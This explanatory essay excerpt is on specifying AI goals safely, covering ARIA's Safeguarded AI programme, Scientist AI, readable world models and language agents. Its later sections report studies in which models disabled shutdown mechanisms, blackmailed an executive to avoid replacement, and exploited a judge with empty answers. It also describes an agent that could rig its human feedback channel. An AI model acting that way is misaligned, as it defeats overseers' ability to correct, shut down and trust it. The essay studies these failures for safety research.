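The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million programme based on these ideas. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could run physical systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

The programme has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then its director, explains that he cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan she wrote after succeeding him as director, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools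 for writing and checking proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

ARIA then dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency is now funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

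ARIA chose cybersecurity because it is urgent and gives faster feedback, but it is also a field where ontology identification is relatively easy. A firewall's specification mentions packets, keys and memory addresses, and the software operates on the same things. Proofs can be very useful there. Ammann points to seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks in tests, including on a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

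The results will therefore give little evidence about whether a specification can use a word like "person" or "harm" reliably. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Her plan includes research on auditing tools, such as software that searches for edge cases and hidden assumptions.

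### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, wants to build a system that explains the world without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) calls this system Scientist AI and suggests using it as a guardrail for AI agents. In June 2025, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea.

Scientist AI would consider many theories T of the observed data D and weight each by its probability. To judge an action a, it would calculate

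P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(harm | a, T) · P(T | D), summed over the theories,

and block the action if the result was too high. Averaging over theories makes the system less likely to be confidently wrong when several explanations fit the data. But each theory needs some way to determine which of its states count as harm, so every theory needs its own φ.

Readable theories would make this much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues describe encouraging them by favouring theories that the system can translate into ordinary language and back with little error. This ensures that the text preserves the theory's content, but not that the words have their usual meanings. Suppose a translator writes "glass" for diamond and "diamond" for glass, then swaps them again when it translates back. It would recover every theory perfectly, but people reading the text would confuse the two materials. A translator trained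 on a lot of human writing is unlikely to swap two common words. It is more likely to go wrong when a new category has no English name and it has to pick the nearest word.

### The cost of readability

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. A recent experiment with puzzle games found that readability reduced performance very little, but the setting suited readable models.

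In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 5 learn games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players aren't told the rules or the goal. The system explores a game and writes each guess about the rules as a short Python program. It tests every program against all the transitions it has seen, and must revise or withdraw any that fail before it explores further. It then merges related guesses and translates the result into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

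In one game, the system first made 11 guesses about four kinds of button. It later replaced them with a single rule, that pressing a button only rearranges the coloured tiles. Button presses therefore never change the number of tiles of each colour, so if someone recolours the only yellow tile, a level that needs one can't be won. The system proved this without trying every sequence of moves.

It averaged 99.9 out of 100 on the 25 public games, compared with 100.0 for the two best systems. The finished models were small, with a median of six object types and ten rules per game, so a designer could read one in a few minutes. But the games are deterministic and take place on coloured grids, which are much easier to describe in a few rules than a kitchen. The score also leaves out much of the exploration. The verified solutions took 7,448 actions in total, while all play, including exploration,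 took 24,604.

The same study shows that a valid proof from learned rules can still be wrong about the world. Pan and colleagues altered two levels so that the player's budget was just too small to win, and ran the system three times on each. All six runs produced a valid proof that the level was impossible, along with a minimum cost for winning it. In two runs, that minimum was higher than the game's true minimum because the learned rules were wrong. After the researchers told the system that a cheaper win existed, it revised its rules and found the correct minimum in both cases.

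An error like this could make an agent give up on something it could do. Suppose the true minimum cost of winning is 19, but the model lacks a shortcut and the agent proves that the cost is at least 22. With a budget of 20, the agent would wrongly conclude that the level was impossible. According to Pan and colleagues, this can't happen if the model can reproduce every optimal way of winning the real game. They could check the costs because they knew the true minimum, which a designer whose agent works in an unfamiliar place wouldn't know.

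### Learning only between versions

Another option is to let the agent learn as freely as a neural network allows, but only before each release. The designers fit φ to the finished model, test it, and then keep the model fixed while people use it, whereas Leventov's proposal only slows learning down. Developers of language models already do something similar to this option, since they normally fix a model's weights before releasing it.

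This prevents the gradual drift that could turn a diamond-making agent into one that switches on lamps, and it gives the designers a definite moment to check φ. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a related rule under which a verified system is approved for a limited time, then shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again.

Designers could reduce the human work of checking a new version by running both versions on scenes recorded while the old one was in use. If the two φs disagree on 0.2 per cent of a million scenes, people need to look at only those 2,000. But this comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make. To find those, the designers need many independently labelled scenes. If φ is wrong in one scene in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 scenes has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. A planner may still produce scenes unlike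 any in the sample.

Ammann describes a way to shorten the period the guarantees have to cover. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simple, cautious controller stands by as a backup. The verifier only has to show that the next couple of steps will leave the system in a state from which the backup can make it safe. If it can't show this, the backup takes over. For the warehouse robot, φ would then need to be right about states predicted a moment ahead, which is easier than an hour ahead. This doesn't help with harm that takes longer to appear, or with a backup that relies on the same faulty φ.

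The main drawback of learning only between versions is that the agent can't make full use of what it discovers. If a shop starts selling a new kind of stone the day after a release, the agent may handle it badly until the next release. More frequent releases reduce this problem but leave less time for testing.

An agent's ontology may also change while its weights stay fixed. Pan and colleagues' system starts each game without any guesses about its rules. Over the 25 games it recorded 742 concepts, which it stored as Python programs outside the language model. An agent that keeps notes can therefore develop new categories during use, even if nobody retrains its network. To confine learning to the time between versions, designers would have to restrict the notes too, which would limit much of what makes such an agent useful in unfamiliar places.

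### Asking when two maps disagree

An agent could instead keep learning and ask people when it isn't sure what its goal refers to. Asking about every doubt would make it tiresome to use. It would be more practical to keep several candidate maps and ask only when the maps lead to different rankings of the agent's plans.

Suppose a shop robot has to find as many diamonds as possible each day but has time to search only one drawer. Some drawers also contain moissanite, a gemstone that looks like diamond and can fool many heat-conduction testers. The robot's labelled examples included no moissanite, so a map that counts only diamonds (map A) fits them as well as one that also counts moissanite (map B).

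| Day | Plan | Diamonds according to map A | Diamonds according to map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Search drawer 1 | 12 | 14 |
| Monday | Search drawer 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Tuesday | Search drawer 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Tuesday | Search drawer 4 | 2 | 11 |

On Monday the two maps give different numbers, but both rank drawer 1 first, so the robot searches it without asking. On Tuesday map A ranks drawer 3 first and map B ranks drawer 4 first, so the robot shows someone a piece of moissanite and asks whether it counts. The answer rules out one of the maps, so the robot won't have to ask again.

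Averaging the maps, which Arbital warns against, would give a worse result. If the robot considers them equally likely, drawer 3 has an expected score of 6 and drawer 4 has 6.5. So it searches drawer 4, where it finds only two diamonds if map A is right.

An agent that maximises its expected score asks only when it expects to gain more from the answer than it loses by spending time on the question. If the robot considers the two maps equally likely, learning which is right before choosing gives it an expected (6 + 11)/2 = 8.5 stones, 2 more than without asking. It will therefore ask if the question takes less time than finding two stones. If it is instead 90 per cent confident in map B, drawer 4 has an expected score of 10.1, and asking raises this only to 10.5. If a question takes as much time as finding one stone, the robot no longer asks, even if its confidence is misplaced. Designers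 who want it to ask whenever the rankings differ have to make that a rule.

When nobody is available to answer, the robot could choose the plan with the best worst case. On Tuesday it would choose drawer 3, which is sure to yield six, over drawer 4, which might yield only two. If map B is right, the robot gets five fewer stones than it could have. This rule becomes less useful as the list of maps grows. A map that counts only diamonds made of pure carbon-12 would probably give every drawer a score of 0, so every plan would have the same worst case.

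A longer list also means more questions. If each of 20 maps has an independent 5 per cent chance of leading to a different plan from the usual one, at least one will do so in about 64 per cent of decisions. A short list avoids this but may leave out the correct map. If every map on the list counts moissanite as diamond, the robot never asks about it.

People may disagree about borderline cases that depend on values, such as the chimpanzee. The agent can still ask them, but it also needs to know whose answer to follow.

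### Who counts as a programmer?

A more basic objection, from Arbital, is that "programmer" is also a term in the agent's goal. An agent that defines programmers as things made of fundamental carbon atoms will no longer be able to identify them when it learns about quantum fields, so it couldn't ask them what "programmer" means.

The designers could avoid this by specifying a channel instead of a person, such as text typed at a certain keyboard. But this makes the answer a percept goal, so a capable agent that prefers map B could arrange for the keyboard to send "yes". A password or digital signature would make this harder, though the agent might still influence whoever holds the key by choosing what to show them.

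Arbital suggests having the agent identify its programmers by looking for what caused its code. This could still work after the agent's model of physics changes, but it requires a model with readable causes, and those causes also include the programmers' teachers and the company that paid them.

In *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and an AI system share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The system does well only if it learns from the person, so it has a reason to ask questions and no reason to fake the answers. Dalrymple and colleagues include this framework among the ways to create specifications, but note that it needs assumptions about how a person's behaviour reflects their preferences. The framework also assumes that the system's model already distinguishes the person from everything else.

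This objection is more serious for a future agent that rebuilds its whole picture of physics than for a shop robot, because learning about moissanite gives the robot no reason to doubt who its owner is. Designers can test the map for "programmer" more thoroughly than any other and limit the agent's power over its communication channel.

### Goals in ordinary language

One apparently easy solution is to write "find the diamonds, but don't break anything" and let a large language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing, work out what the words mean. Dalrymple and colleagues put this near the bottom of their ranking, at level 2, because a black-box system interprets the specification.

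Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue for language agents in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent is a program built around a language model that stores its observations, beliefs, goals and plans as text. The language model reads this text and decides what to do next. People can give the agent a goal by writing it down, without designing a reward, and they can read its plans. The goal and the beliefs are in the same language, so the goal doesn't have to be translated into a separate ontology.

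This is an advantage if the agent works mostly with text. The studies described earlier found that language models' internal concepts resemble human ones quite closely. "Diamond" is also an easy word for them. A model can also account for many exceptions that designers would forget to list. Given a report that a robot found diamonds by smashing a display case, it is likely to recognise that the robot broke something.

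A robot that plans with a latent world model benefits less from this. Its planner produces lists of numbers, which the language model can't judge until something turns them into words or pictures. That translator is part of φ and can make the same mistakes as any other φ.

### Concepts in unfamiliar cases

A language model may also define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, using concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions about 94 per cent of the time, but made many more mistakes when they had to recognise, write or edit examples of them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but the result is still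 a reason not to treat a good definition of "harm" as proof that a model will recognise harm.

Planners make this problem worse because they search for cases the interpreter gets wrong. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which one language model learned to answer questions and another judged its answers. The first model stopped answering and wrote only short openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. Other judges made similar mistakes, and some even accepted a single punctuation mark. The researchers largely fixed this by training a judge on examples of such empty answers, but another search might find a trick they hadn't seen.

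Pan and colleagues provide more recent evidence about unfamiliar surroundings. They gave their impossible levels to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models of 2026, with tools for writing code. In 12 runs, the models found the correct minimum cost only once. On one level, Astra claimed without proof that the minimum was at least 22, when it was 19. This test concerned the rules of a game rather than the meanings of words, but an agent that has to decide whether a plan will break something needs to understand both "break" and its surroundings.

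### Stating a limit and keeping to it

In a language agent, the same model that interprets the goal also chooses the actions. It may interpret a limit correctly and still cross it, as researchers have observed in tests.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks, even when explicitly told not to interfere with it. In some versions of the test, they did this in up to 97 per cent of runs. The rate varied greatly with the wording and position of the instructions, so it doesn't measure how often models disobey in ordinary use.

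Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models from several developers in an invented company, where some blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Direct instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the results don't show that such behavior is likely.

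A translation map can't fix this kind of failure, because the model already understands the words correctly. Ammann makes a related point about Constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written list of principles. People can read the principles, but it isn't entirely clear how they affect the model's behaviour. In her 2026 plan for the ARIA programme, she treats whether leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question.

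Designers can depend less on how the language model would act by keeping a hand-written planner and using the model only to judge predicted outcomes. The planner then rejects every plan that the model classifies as crossing the limit, even if the model would have chosen that plan itself. But because the planner compares thousands of plans, it is more likely to find an outcome that the model approves for no good reason, the equivalent of "Thought process:".
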